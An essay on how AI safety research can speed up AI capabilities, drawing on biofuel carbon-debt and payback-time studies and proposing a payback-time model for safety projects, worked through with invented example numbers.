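# Judging AI safety research that also speeds up AI capabilities: payback times and time horizons

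## How can safety research speed up dangerous AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly, and developers use it to make models follow instructions. A model that follows instructions is more likely to do what its makers intended and is also much easier to sell. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) shows both motives, quoting OpenAI on using RLHF to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned" and Google on using it to "further improve Bard", its chatbot at the time.

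AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Much of it concerns catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Some of this work also improves capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do, whether or not it does what people want. Dangerous systems may then exist sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives one reason for concern. It argues that safety researchers learn from the AI systems they have, so if developers replace each generation twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to study AI at any given level of capability.

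A capability spillover is any effect of safety work that makes AI more capable, more profitable or better funded. Measuring one requires estimating what would have happened without the work. If a company would have found the same technique four months later, the spillover is four months' use of it. The forum post *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* suggests that researchers ask, before publishing, how much effort other people will put into exploiting the technique and how their results would compare with "the world where I don't publish". The post warns that even a rush of capability researchers into a safety field might add less progress than it appears to, since the same people would have been improving models some other way.

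Safety research also slows capabilities a little, compared with a baseline in which its hardware is used for other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that a chip running safety experiments neither serves customers nor advances the frontier. Its reference case gives 50 percent of computing power to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. A full estimate of safety research's spillover into capabilities subtracts the slowdown from occupying hardware.

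Interpretability and evaluation research may also speed up AI capabilities. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs. Evaluation research builds and runs tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave. Both mostly produce knowledge about a model, whereas RLHF changes the model itself, so their effect on capabilities is probably less direct.

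Some of the overlap between safety and capabilities comes from how people define "alignment". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a common usage in which an AI system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Under that definition, all alignment work is also capabilities work, because it improves the system's ability to do tasks. If alignment instead means that a powerful system does not pursue its own goals at people's expense, achieving it need not make the system better at anything else.

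### Four routes from safety work to faster progress

**A technique can improve models directly.** *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared two ways of training a model to solve maths problems: outcome supervision, which rewards a correct final answer, and process supervision, which rewards each correct step. The paper argues that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse and leaves the model less room to reach the reward by an unintended path. Process supervision also produced better results, so its "alignment tax", the performance lost by using a safer method, was negative. The paper treats this as good news, since companies under pressure to release the most capable model will adopt a safety method more readily if it doesn't reduce performance. That may well be right, but the performance gain also makes the method a capability spillover. The paper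 says it is unknown whether the result holds outside maths.

**An insight can inspire capability research elsewhere.** Adversarial training teaches a network on inputs that someone has altered to fool it as badly as possible. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recounts that the best-known version of the method made image classifiers harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary images, and made training considerably more expensive, so it would not have been considered capability research. Other researchers then found that adversarial training improved the overall performance of language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard this as a one-off with little further potential, and they may be right. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* separates small gains of that sort, made within an existing approach, from the discovery of a new approach, such as a better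 model architecture. Its author expects interpretability to contribute little to the small gains, but is less confident that it will never lead to a new approach.

**A product can attract investment.** One commenter on the same post considers this a bigger effect than most direct improvements. When people see that AI has become useful, they invest in it, found companies and launch products. The companies then look for more capabilities to gain an advantage over one another. A safety technique can start this sequence by fixing the problem that kept a product off the market. Chatbots trained with RLHF are the usual example, though researchers disagree about how much of the investment would have come anyway.

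**People and tools can move to capability work.** Hendrycks and Mazeika give a small example from Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for measuring whether AI agents behave morally. To finish its experiments in a reasonable time, the team modified a widely used software library so that it generated text with the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. This also helped other GPT-2 users, although other tools already offered similar speedups.

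The GPQA test, which was created for safety research, consists of 448 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the subject score 65 percent, and skilled non-experts with web access score 34 percent. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on how closely safety benchmarks track general capabilities, quotes the test's intended purpose as "realistic scalable oversight experiments", meaning experiments in how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers now use the hardest 198 questions to measure how capable a new model is, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls them "a standard frontier evaluation". Researchers' skills can also move from safety to capabilities work. Someone who learns to train large models in order to study their failures can later take a job making them better, and no paper will record that transfer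 of skills.

### The safety-capabilities balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the most explicit guidance for researchers on this problem. They note that a smarter model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage, by itself or in the wrong hands. So a better score on a safety test is weak evidence of greater safety if the researcher got it by making the model smarter in general. They call such general gains "capabilities externalities". The term is narrower than capability spillover, which also covers money.

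Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by becoming more accurate, better calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right), or more honest. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They also criticize training on users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models, and a model trained to please users across many tasks will tend to become smarter.

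They propose improving the *balance* between safety and capabilities. Under their proposal, researchers should measure and report both how much a method advances its safety goal and how it affects some indicator of general capability, such as accuracy at classifying images. They recommend that researchers who want to be more cautious avoid general capability gains altogether. They show that this is possible in at least one field, anomaly detection, where a system flags inputs unlike anything it has seen before. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without improving the classifier.

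To make the habit routine they designed an "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire of fifteen items for authors to attach to their papers ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential). The first eight concern how the work might reduce that risk, and the last leaves room for clarifications. The six in between concern the balance:

- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
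- What is one way in which it hastens general capabilities or the onset of existential risks?
- Does it advance tasks that capability researchers usually work on?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning or planning?
- In humans, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question?
- Does the safety gain come along with, or as a result of, other advances in AI?

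A "yes" to any of the last four counts as evidence of a spillover and does not settle the matter.

Researchers have used the sheet with varying candour. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on RLHF, concedes that better modelling of human feedback may further improve capabilities and so hasten existential risk. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an interpretability paper, answers the first of the six questions by stating that the work "mainly improves transparency and control". *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) says, "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." These answers are short, use words rather than numbers, and come from people with an interest in the result, so it would be hard to use them to compare two projects. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes a similar proposal, that every technical alignment paper include a short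 assessment of whether its technique would help malicious or irresponsible people misuse AI.

Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study the safety problems of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected safety problems need no such advance, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build the stronger systems. This reply seems sound, but it also weakens the advice to avoid advancing capabilities. If the rest of the field will build those systems regardless, a safety team's own contribution changes their arrival date very little. How much this weakens the advice depends on the baseline, and the sheet does not include an estimate of it.

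The sheet's questions are also in tension with one another. The eighth is whether an approach trades off strongly against capabilities or economic value, because companies will drop a safety method that sacrifices too much of either. Yet the next six questions treat capability gains as a drawback. The ideal method therefore leaves capabilities roughly unchanged, which rules out quite a lot of useful work, including process supervision.

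### Differential technological development

This advice draws on an older and broader idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development. In a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, he argued that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, but people can influence how fast different technologies develop and, to some extent, in which order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. A development that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral. Applied to AI, the principle favours safety research over capability research, and safety research with small spillovers over safety research with large ones.

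Deciding which technologies count as protective can be hard. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive but could make its owner more willing to strike first. Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it would help with other risks such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would agree.

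### Amounts without dates

Even if everyone agreed on which effects are protective and how large they are, a safety-capabilities ratio would leave out when those effects occur. Suppose a monitoring tool and a training method each remove the same amount of risk and add the same amount to capabilities. The tool starts protecting people within a year, but its capability gain takes ten years to have an effect. For the training method, these times are reversed. The ratio is the same for both projects, but if dangerous AI arrives in year five, the tool will already be protecting people and will not yet have accelerated capabilities, while the training method will only have accelerated them.

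Bostrom wants defences in place before the weapons they defend against, but his paper gives no way to weigh an early harm against a later benefit when one project brings both. Hendrycks and Mazeika urge researchers to build in safety early, and cite an estimate that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Their question about hastening capabilities comes closest to addressing this trade-off, but an author can answer it without estimating how many days sooner the work would bring those capabilities or when its safety benefit would begin.

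More recent work gives more weight to timing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) examines whether automating AI research would bring offensive capabilities before the defences against them, and suggests that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* treats safety knowledge as a stock that reduces every later hazard, so the earlier the knowledge is gained, the more hazards it reduces.

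Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, puts the spillover itself into equations. In this model a regulator arranges cooperation between AI companies, charges a fee on each deal, and spends the money on alignment research. A share ρ of the funded work leaks into capabilities:

growth of the safety learning rate = α(1 − ρ)rM

growth rate of the companies' AI assets = μ₀ + κρrM

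Here r is the fee, M is the number of deals per unit of time, and μ₀ is the growth rate without leakage. The constants α and κ convert money into safety learning and into faster growth. Companies release their systems once the assets reach a certain value, so faster growth means earlier release. Every deal helps if there is no leakage, but with enough leakage, each extra deal does net harm because it speeds up capabilities more than it improves safety.

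Time passes in this model, but there is no delay between paying for research and learning from it. Safety learning starts to improve as soon as the regulator spends the money. A programme that needs six years to produce its first usable safety method would look the same in these equations as one that needs a month.

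## How do carbon debt and payback time work?

Biofuels often increase emissions before they reduce them. When a grower clears a forest to plant oil palms, much of the forest's carbon enters the atmosphere within a few years. Climate researchers call this initial release a carbon debt. Biodiesel from the palms then replaces some fossil diesel every year for as long as the plantation lasts. The payback time is the number of years it takes for the avoided emissions to equal the debt.

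### Dividing the debt by the yearly saving

In *Land Clearing and the Biofuel Carbon Debt*, Fargione and colleagues (2008) calculated payback times for nine ways of producing biofuel in Brazil, Southeast Asia and the United States. They began with the carbon dioxide (CO2) released by clearing a hectare of land. Soils and plants hold about 2.7 times as much carbon as the atmosphere. When land is cleared, fire and the decay of leaves and fine roots release some of this carbon quickly, while coarse roots, branches and wood products release theirs over decades. The team counted emissions from the first 50 years and left out charcoal, which barely decomposes.

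They then divided each carbon debt between the fuel and the crop's other products. A soybean field produces animal feed as well as oil, so only part of the debt from clearing the land should count towards the fuel. They based the split on market value, which made the fuel's share 39 percent for soybean biodiesel, 83 percent for corn ethanol and 87 percent for palm biodiesel.

The last ingredient is the yearly saving. This is the emissions of the fossil fuel that the biofuel replaces, minus the emissions from producing and burning the biofuel, with an adjustment for any carbon that the soil stores. Then:

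payback time = (carbon debt × fuel's share) ÷ yearly saving

Clearing one hectare of lowland rainforest in Indonesia or Malaysia to grow palms for biodiesel releases 702 tonnes of CO2, of which 87 percent, or about 611 tonnes, is attributed to the biodiesel. Using the fuel from that hectare in place of ordinary diesel saves 7.1 tonnes a year, so the payback time is 611 ÷ 7.1, or 86 years. Until then, total emissions are higher than they would have been with ordinary diesel.

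Seven of the nine scenarios involve ordinary food crops:

| Fuel | Land | Carbon debt (tonnes of CO2 per hectare) | Fuel's share | Yearly saving (tonnes per hectare) | Payback (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugarcane ethanol | Wooded savannah, Brazil | 165 | 100% | 9.8 | 17 |
| Soybean biodiesel | Savannah grassland, Brazil | 85 | 39% | 0.9 | 37 |
| Corn ethanol | Cropland out of use for 15 years, US | 69 | 83% | 1.2 | 48 |
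| Palm biodiesel | Lowland rainforest, Indonesia and Malaysia | 702 | 87% | 7.1 | 86 |
| Corn ethanol | Grassland, US | 134 | 83% | 1.2 | 93 |
| Soybean biodiesel | Amazon rainforest, Brazil | 737 | 39% | 0.9 | 319 |
| Palm biodiesel | Peatland rainforest, Indonesia and Malaysia | 3,452 | 87% | 7.1 | 423 |

The other two scenarios involve ethanol made from native prairie plants. On abandoned cropland the debt is 6 tonnes per hectare, which takes about a year to repay, and on marginal cropland there is no debt. Fuel from waste, such as crop residues, also has little or no debt because nobody has to clear land for it.

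Payback time depends on the yearly saving as much as on the debt. Excluding the share assigned to the animal feed made from the same crop, soybean biodiesel from Brazilian grassland starts with a fifth of sugarcane's debt, but it takes more than twice as long to repay it because it saves less carbon each year.

The peatland figure is probably too low because Fargione and colleagues counted only 50 years of emissions from the peat. Growers have to drain the peat, which then oxidises and releases about 55 tonnes of CO2 per hectare every year. The fuel's share is 48 tonnes, almost seven times what the fuel saves, so the debt keeps growing for as long as the peat lasts. Peat of average depth could release CO2 for about 120 years, and counting all of it raises the payback time to more than 840 years. Dividing the debt by the yearly saving works best when most of the harm happens at the start.

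*Carbon Payback Times for Crop-based Biofuel Expansion in the Tropics* reports a similar pattern using more detailed data on crop locations and yields. Expanding into productive tropical ecosystems causes net emissions for decades to centuries, while using degraded or already cultivated land gives almost immediate savings. Higher yields and better refining shorten the payback time, as does replacing a dirtier fuel, such as petroleum from unconventional sources. For biofuel grown on carbon-rich land, the payback time is still several decades or more.

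### Clearing in other places

Searchinger and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, argue that growing biofuel crops on existing farmland often causes land to be cleared elsewhere, so it may not avoid a carbon debt. If American refiners buy corn to make ethanol, corn becomes more expensive. People still want nearly as much food as before, so farmers around the world plough up forest and grassland to grow it.

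The team used a model of world agriculture to simulate an extra 56 billion litres of US corn ethanol, which uses the corn from 12.8 million hectares. In the simulation, corn prices rise by 40 percent and US corn exports fall by 62 percent. Farmers need to replace only part of the missing corn, because ethanol production leaves a grain by-product that replaces about a third of the lost animal feed, and higher prices reduce consumption slightly. But farmers in other countries usually grow less per hectare, so they need more land to produce the same amount. Farmers worldwide bring 10.8 million hectares into cultivation, including 2.8 million in Brazil, 2.3 million in China and India, and 2.2 million in the US itself.

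Searchinger and colleagues assumed that farmers in each region would clear the same mix of forest, savannah and grassland as they had in the 1990s. This gave average emissions of 351 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per cleared hectare. (CO2 equivalent counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming.) At that rate, clearing 10.8 million hectares emits about 296 tonnes for each hectare of corn used for ethanol. Each hectare of that corn saves 1.8 tonnes a year, so the payback time is about 165 years (296 ÷ 1.8). The paper's unrounded calculation gives 167.

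This reversed the usual finding on corn ethanol. GREET, a widely used model of fuel emissions, put ethanol at 74 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule of energy, 20 percent below petrol's 92 grams. It included only 0.82 grams for the conversion of land to farming. Searchinger and colleagues replaced this with their own estimate of 104 grams, which spread the emissions from land conversion over 30 years of fuel production. Ethanol's emissions were then 93 percent higher than petrol's. Since 104 grams is more than petrol's total, ethanol would emit more over 30 years even if growing, refining and burning it caused no emissions. Many earlier studies had mentioned land-use change but left it out of their calculations because it was hard to measure.

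Indirect effects also make it harder to write good rules. A ban on biofuel from newly cleared land would lead refiners to buy from existing fields, and food growers would clear new land instead. Payback time also depends on what displaced farmers do next. For Brazilian sugarcane, it could be 4 years if the crop replaces only grazing land, but could rise to 45 years if the ranchers then clear rainforest for their cattle.

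The existence of this effect is easier to defend than any estimate of its size. Searchinger and colleagues also tried a more favourable scenario, in which better yields supply a fifth of the replacement grain, clearing releases half as much carbon per hectare, and ethanol saves 40 percent before land-use change, and the payback time fell to 34 years. Dumortier and colleagues (2009) ran a modified version of the same agricultural model under various assumptions and got payback times from 31 to 180 years. O'Hare, Plevin and colleagues (2009), in *Proper accounting for time increases crop-based biofuels' greenhouse gas deficit versus petroleum*, used a different economic model, which produced much lower land-use emissions. Dividing their carbon debt by their yearly saving gives a payback time of about 26 years. The lowest of these estimates are close to 30 years, so researchers could reasonably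 disagree about whether corn ethanol helps at all over a 30-year period.

The disagreement matters legally in the United States, where the Renewable Fuel Standard requires minimum volumes of biofuel. The law sets a threshold for corn ethanol's lifecycle emissions at 80 percent of petrol's, which leaves little room for emissions from land-use change if ethanol emits about 20 percent less than petrol before they are counted. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board described a "vigorous scientific debate" about whether corn ethanol meets the threshold. The ethanol trade group ACE (2023) called the board's letter misleading and said that GREET reflects the best available science.

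The EPA has since raised the required volumes for 2026 and 2027 to the highest in the programme's history, according to Biofuels International's *EPA finalises record renewable fuel standards for biodiesel growth* (2026). Zimmerman (2026) reports in *Clean Fuels Thanks President for Higher RFS Volumes* that they took effect in June 2026. The size of the land-use effect now matters more, because growing more crops for fuel creates a larger carbon debt if the effect is real.

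### What would have happened to the land?

A payback time depends on two baselines, one for the fuel and one for the land. The fuel baseline is usually petrol or diesel. Fargione and colleagues assumed that uncleared land would have kept the carbon it had. They noted that if the land was still gaining carbon, the debt should include the future storage that clearing prevents. Searchinger and colleagues included up to 30 years of lost growth for young forests. They did not count the extra carbon the land could hold if it were managed for storage, for example by replanting trees.

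Mitchell, Harmon and O'Connell (2012), in *Carbon debt and carbon sequestration parity in forest bioenergy production*, show how much the land baseline can matter. They simulated forests that supply wood as a replacement for fossil fuels, and separated two milestones. A forest repays its debt when its remaining carbon, plus the fossil carbon that its wood has replaced, equals the carbon it held before harvesting began. It reaches carbon sequestration parity when the same total equals the carbon it would hold if nobody had harvested it. In symbols:

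debt repayment: S(t) + ηH(t) = S(0)

sequestration parity: S(t) + ηH(t) = U(t)

Here S(t) is the carbon in the harvested forest in year t, U(t) is the carbon in the same forest without harvesting, and H(t) is the carbon in all the wood taken so far. The conversion factor η is the amount of fossil carbon that each tonne of wood carbon replaces. It averages about 0.51, because wood provides less energy than fossil fuel for the same emissions.

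The team ran 252 scenarios that varied the forest's growth, history and harvesting, and tested each with seven values of η. Former farmland mostly repaid its debt within a year, since it had almost no carbon to lose. Yet it took longer than any other land to reach parity, because it would have grown into forest if left alone and it provided little wood to burn in its early years. Old-growth forest took from 19 to more than 1,000 years to repay its debt, but tended to reach parity sooner than the others. Its two milestones are close together because it already holds nearly as much carbon as it ever will. Most scenarios needed well over 100 years to reach parity, and those with clear-cutting every 25 years often needed more than 1,000.

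Parity seems the better test when leaving the forest alone is a realistic option. It is less useful when the owner would have cut the trees for timber anyway or sold the land to a developer. In those cases, the baseline should include the timber harvest or the houses.

Lamers and Junginger (2013), in *The 'debt' is in the detail*, make the same distinction, using "payback" for a return to the pre-harvest carbon level and "parity" for catching up with a reference case. They find that forest carbon studies differ in assumptions and regional scope. Manomet Center for Conservation Sciences' *A Global Meta-Analysis of Forest Bioenergy Greenhouse Gas Emissions Accounting Studies (1991-2012)* covers 39 studies, most of which conclude that forests eventually repay the initial debt. The long waits in Mitchell and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because "eventually" can mean more than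 a century.

### How long should the accounting last?

After choosing a baseline, researchers must also decide how many years of emissions and savings to count. Palm biodiesel from lowland rainforest is still about 398 tonnes per hectare in debt after 30 years, but after 100 years it shows a net saving of 99 tonnes. Sugarcane ethanol on savannah has repaid its debt within 30 years, while soybean biodiesel from the Amazon is still in debt after 100.

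Searchinger and colleagues chose 30 years because emission cuts in that period would be both difficult and important for avoiding irreversible damage, and because people tended to see ethanol as a temporary fuel that something better would replace.

The second reason concerns how long anyone will make the fuel, which is a different matter from how long its effects last. O'Hare and colleagues complain that people often confuse three periods:

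- The production period is the time during which the biofuel replaces fossil fuel. If it ends before the payback time, the fuel never repays its debt.
- The analytic horizon is the period over which researchers count the consequences, and it can run long after production ends.
- The policy period runs until the date in a law or target, such as California's goal of making its transport fuels 10 percent less warming by 2020.

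A long analytic horizon also requires guesses about what happens to the land afterwards. If the land turns back into forest, it recovers some of the lost carbon. O'Hare and colleagues call this regrowth "unknowable" decades in advance and suggest that it may be wrong to credit a biofuel with it.

### Do early emissions count for more?

Simple payback treats a tonne of CO2 today as equal to a tonne in 25 years. O'Hare and colleagues object that the earlier tonne has more time to warm the planet before any given date. They use a standard formula, the Bern carbon cycle model, for the fraction of a CO2 release that is still in the atmosphere after t years:

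0.217 + 0.259e^(−t/172.9) + 0.338e^(−t/18.51) + 0.186e^(−t/1.186)

About half of the carbon dioxide from a release is still in the atmosphere after 30 years, and 36 percent after 100. If we add up the amount left in each year of a 30-year window, a tonne released in year 20 counts for only 40 percent as much as a tonne released at the start. In a 100-year window it counts for 84 percent as much, so a shorter window gives early emissions more weight relative to later ones.

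O'Hare and colleagues applied the formula to corn ethanol. In their example, producers make the fuel for 25 years, after which the land slowly recovers half of the carbon its plants had lost. There are three possible dates at which ethanol could be said to break even with petrol:

- **After 15 years**, ethanol has left less CO2 in the atmosphere than petrol would have. This comes early because some of the CO2 from clearing has already gone, while petrol's emissions are more recent.
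- **After about 26 years**, the yearly savings would equal the debt in a simple sum. By then production has already stopped.
- **After about 50 years**, the two fuels have caused the same cumulative warming.

The authors reject the 15-year date because by then the planet has been warmer for 15 years, and the resulting sea-level rise, ecosystem damage and ocean heat remain. They prefer to compare fuels by cumulative radiative forcing, the total extra heat that a fuel's emissions trap up to the analytic horizon. On this measure ethanol is 15 percent worse than petrol over 30 years, whereas simple averaging over 30 years of production makes it 5 percent better. The weighting of early emissions explains only part of that gap, because their example also assumes 25 years of production instead of 30. Simple averaging over 25 years would already make ethanol about 1 percent worse.

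Levasseur's thesis (2011), which includes the 2010 paper *Considering Time in LCA*, extended this reasoning to other gases and products. Life-cycle assessment (LCA) adds up the environmental effects of a product from raw materials to disposal. It usually counts the warming from each greenhouse gas over the 100 years after its release. For a building that lasts 75 years, this means counting the warming from the first year's emissions until year 100 and from the last year's emissions until year 175, even if the study is meant to cover one century.

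Dynamic life-cycle assessment, the thesis's alternative, uses one end date for everything. Researchers list how much of each gas enters the atmosphere in each year, then calculate the warming that each release causes between its own date and the end of the window:

warming in year t = sum, over all gases and all years j up to t, of (amount released in year j) × (warming per tonne, t − j years after release)

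Adding up the yearly results gives the cumulative warming. The method treats each gas separately because gases stay in the atmosphere for different lengths of time. A tonne of methane causes 72 times as much warming as a tonne of CO2 over 20 years, but only 25 times as much over 100 years. Levasseur applied the method to an EPA study of biofuels and found that its results could differ enough from those of the usual method to change whether a fuel met its legal target.

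The same reasoning gives delay a value. Suppose a forest stores a tonne of CO2 for 48 years and then burns down. Over a century, a tonne of CO2 emitted to the atmosphere adds up to about 48 tonne-years (tonnes multiplied by the years they remain there). Levasseur compares two ways of crediting the forest. The Moura-Costa method treats storing one tonne for 48 years as cancelling a one-tonne emission. The Lashof method treats storage as postponing an emission by 48 years, which moves 19 of the 48 tonne-years past the end of the century and gives a credit of 0.4 tonnes. The Lashof method seems more accurate, since some of the CO2 would have left the atmosphere anyway, but its credit comes entirely from ignoring what happens after year 100.

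Delay can even make some later years hotter. While the forest holds its tonne, oceans and plants absorb less CO2 from the air, so when the forest burns, the atmosphere contains more CO2 for a time than if nobody had planted it. Levasseur reports this argument from the climate researcher Kirschbaum and concludes that the value of temporary storage depends on which effects one measures. Storage reduces the total heat over the window, which matters for sea-level rise, but may raise the temperature in particular years.

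### Discounting

Economists usually give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B ÷ (1 + r)^t today. Discounting tonnes of CO2 in this way would lengthen payback times and make some infinite. At 3 percent a year, sugarcane ethanol would take 24 years to repay its carbon debt instead of 17. Palm biodiesel would never repay its debt of 611 tonnes, because its saving of 7.1 tonnes a year would be worth only 237 tonnes today even if it continued forever.

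O'Hare and colleagues consider this a mistake, because discounting applies to value and not to physical quantities. In their example, a gallon of water in July is worth more than a gallon in January to someone whose garden needs water in July, but almost nothing to someone whose house is on fire in January. No single discount rate on gallons gives the right answer in both cases. For fuels, they recommend estimating the heat that emissions trap in each year, converting it into economic damage, and only then discounting that damage.

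They did this for corn ethanol over 100 years, assuming that damage is proportional to the heat. The table gives ethanol's result compared with petrol's, and a positive number means that ethanol is worse:

| Discount rate | If the land partly recovers | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −8% | +4% |
| 3% | +3% | +11% |
| 7% | +16% | +20% |

Ethanol beats petrol only if the land recovers and there is no discounting. Levasseur calls the choice of discount rate more political than scientific. The EPA study that the thesis reanalysed used discount rates of 0, 2 and 3 percent and time horizons of 30, 50 and 100 years.

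O'Hare and colleagues also warn that damage is not really proportional to heat, because some losses are irreversible. If the Greenland ice cap collapses in year 40, emission savings in year 41 come too late to prevent it, but their simple model would still count those savings as if the collapse had not happened.

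## How can payback time be calculated for safety research?

Nobody seems to have published a way to calculate a payback time for AI safety research, so the model below is a new one adapted from the biofuel formula. It is untested, and its worked examples use invented numbers.

The closest existing idea comes from a forum post, *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*. The post argues that most practical alignment techniques somewhat hasten powerful AI and somewhat improve the chance of a good outcome, and it recommends comparing the two amounts instead of sorting techniques into good and bad. A payback time also accounts for when these effects occur, which the ratio leaves out.

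The word "debt" already has another meaning in this field. *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026) defines AI safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps between the safety approach an AI system has and the one it needs. Developers build up this debt when they rely on safety measures that won't work on more advanced models, much as programmers create "technical debt" by taking shortcuts in their code. That debt comes from doing too little safety work, whereas the harm in the payback model is a side effect of doing it.

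### The model

Suppose a team starts a safety project today. The model needs five quantities:

- The **arrival date (T)** is when AI able to cause a global catastrophe first exists, in years from the start of the project.
- The **net acceleration (Δ)** is how many days earlier that AI arrives because of the project, after subtracting what others would have done anyway.
- The **value of a day (c)** is how much one extra day before arrival lowers the probability of catastrophe.
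- The **lag (L)** is the number of years between doing the work and its first safety benefit.
- The **yearly benefit (b)** is how much each year of use after the lag lowers the probability of catastrophe at arrival.

The project's harm and benefit are then:

harm = c × Δ

benefit = b × (T − L), or zero if T is less than L

Each year that a method is in use lowers the risk when dangerous AI arrives, because researchers find and fix the method's weaknesses while developers learn to apply it. Only the years between the end of the lag and the arrival of dangerous AI count.

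The payback time is the arrival date at which the harm and the benefit would be equal:

payback time = L + (c × Δ) ÷ b

The project lowers overall risk only if dangerous AI arrives after the payback time. The harm, c × Δ, corresponds to the carbon debt, and b corresponds to the yearly saving. The lag has no counterpart in the simple biofuel formula, which assumes savings start immediately.

Acceleration also shortens the time the method is in use. If T is the arrival date without the project, the actual date is Δ ÷ 365 years earlier, so an exact payback time would be longer by Δ ÷ 365 years. This hardly matters for an acceleration of a few days, but it would for one of several months.

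### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that each extra day before arrival lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points, and that the project brings arrival forward by 5 days. The project then raises the probability by 0.005 × 5 = 0.025 percentage points, or one chance in 4,000. The method becomes useful after 2 years and then lowers the probability by 0.01 percentage points for each year of use. It needs 0.025 ÷ 0.01 = 2.5 years of use to offset this increase, so the payback time is 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 years.

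If dangerous AI arrives in year 10, the method has been in use for 8 years and has lowered the risk by 0.08 points. Subtracting the harm of 0.025 points leaves a net fall of 0.055 points. If dangerous AI arrives in year 3, the method has been in use for only one year and the benefit is 0.01 points, so the project has raised the risk by 0.015 points overall. The project also shortens the method's time in use by 5 days, but counting this would change these results by only about 0.0001 points.

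A steady yearly benefit is a strong assumption. Some projects might deliver their whole benefit at once, such as a test that catches one particular dangerous flaw. If the test lowered the risk by 0.04 points as soon as it was ready, the project would be worthwhile if dangerous AI arrived any time after the 2-year lag, but if it lowered the risk by only 0.02 points, the project would never make up for its harm.

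### Work that others would have done

The example assumes that nobody else would have developed the method before dangerous AI arrived. Suppose another team would have produced it one year later. If dangerous AI arrives in year 10, the project gives the world 8 years of use rather than 7, so it deserves credit for only one year's benefit, which is 0.01 points instead of 0.08.

The project's share of the blame also shrinks, but perhaps not by as much as its credit. If the capability gain builds up evenly over the 8 years of use, one year accounts for about 0.6 of the 5 days. The harm is then about 0.003 points, and the project is still worthwhile. But if most of the acceleration comes from a product launch that starts a wave of investment, being a year early could still bring dangerous AI forward by 4 days. The harm would then be 0.02 points, twice the benefit. A later arrival date wouldn't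 help, because the credit would still stop at one year.

The calculation therefore has to use the same baseline for harm and benefit, though in practice people can easily use different ones. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends having worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, partly by arguing that other people would increasingly have done it anyway. A commenter recalls that defenders of such research had said in earlier arguments that it probably would not happen without them. Either claim could be right, but the first reduces both the credit for RLHF's safety benefits and the blame for its spillovers, while the second increases both.

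Claims about a baseline are more useful when they name who would have done the work. In a reply under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter thinks RLHF would probably have been developed anyway, because the leader of the team that built ChatGPT specialised in reinforcement learning and would have turned to language models regardless. The commenter also suggests that people would have neglected RLHF only if some cruder method worked just as well. In that case the cruder method would be the baseline, and RLHF's spillover would be small because it added little beyond that method.

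*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls it a "dangerous argument" to say that pushing capabilities matters little if others would soon do the same. The argument seems sound as accounting if the credit for safety is reduced for the same reason. But if each of five teams would have made the same advance without the others, each can record nearly zero acceleration, although together they caused all of it. A funder deciding whether to support all five should estimate their joint effect.

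Whether a piece of research does net good depends on the other research around it. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* illustrates this with a toy game in which players unlock technologies, and a technology unlocks faster if its prerequisites are strong. The same project could therefore have a short payback time in 2018 and a long one in 2026, or the reverse.

### Estimating the inputs

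One can estimate net acceleration from the top down by guessing what share of overall progress came from the work. Christiano "wildly" guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during 2017–2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about 4 days.

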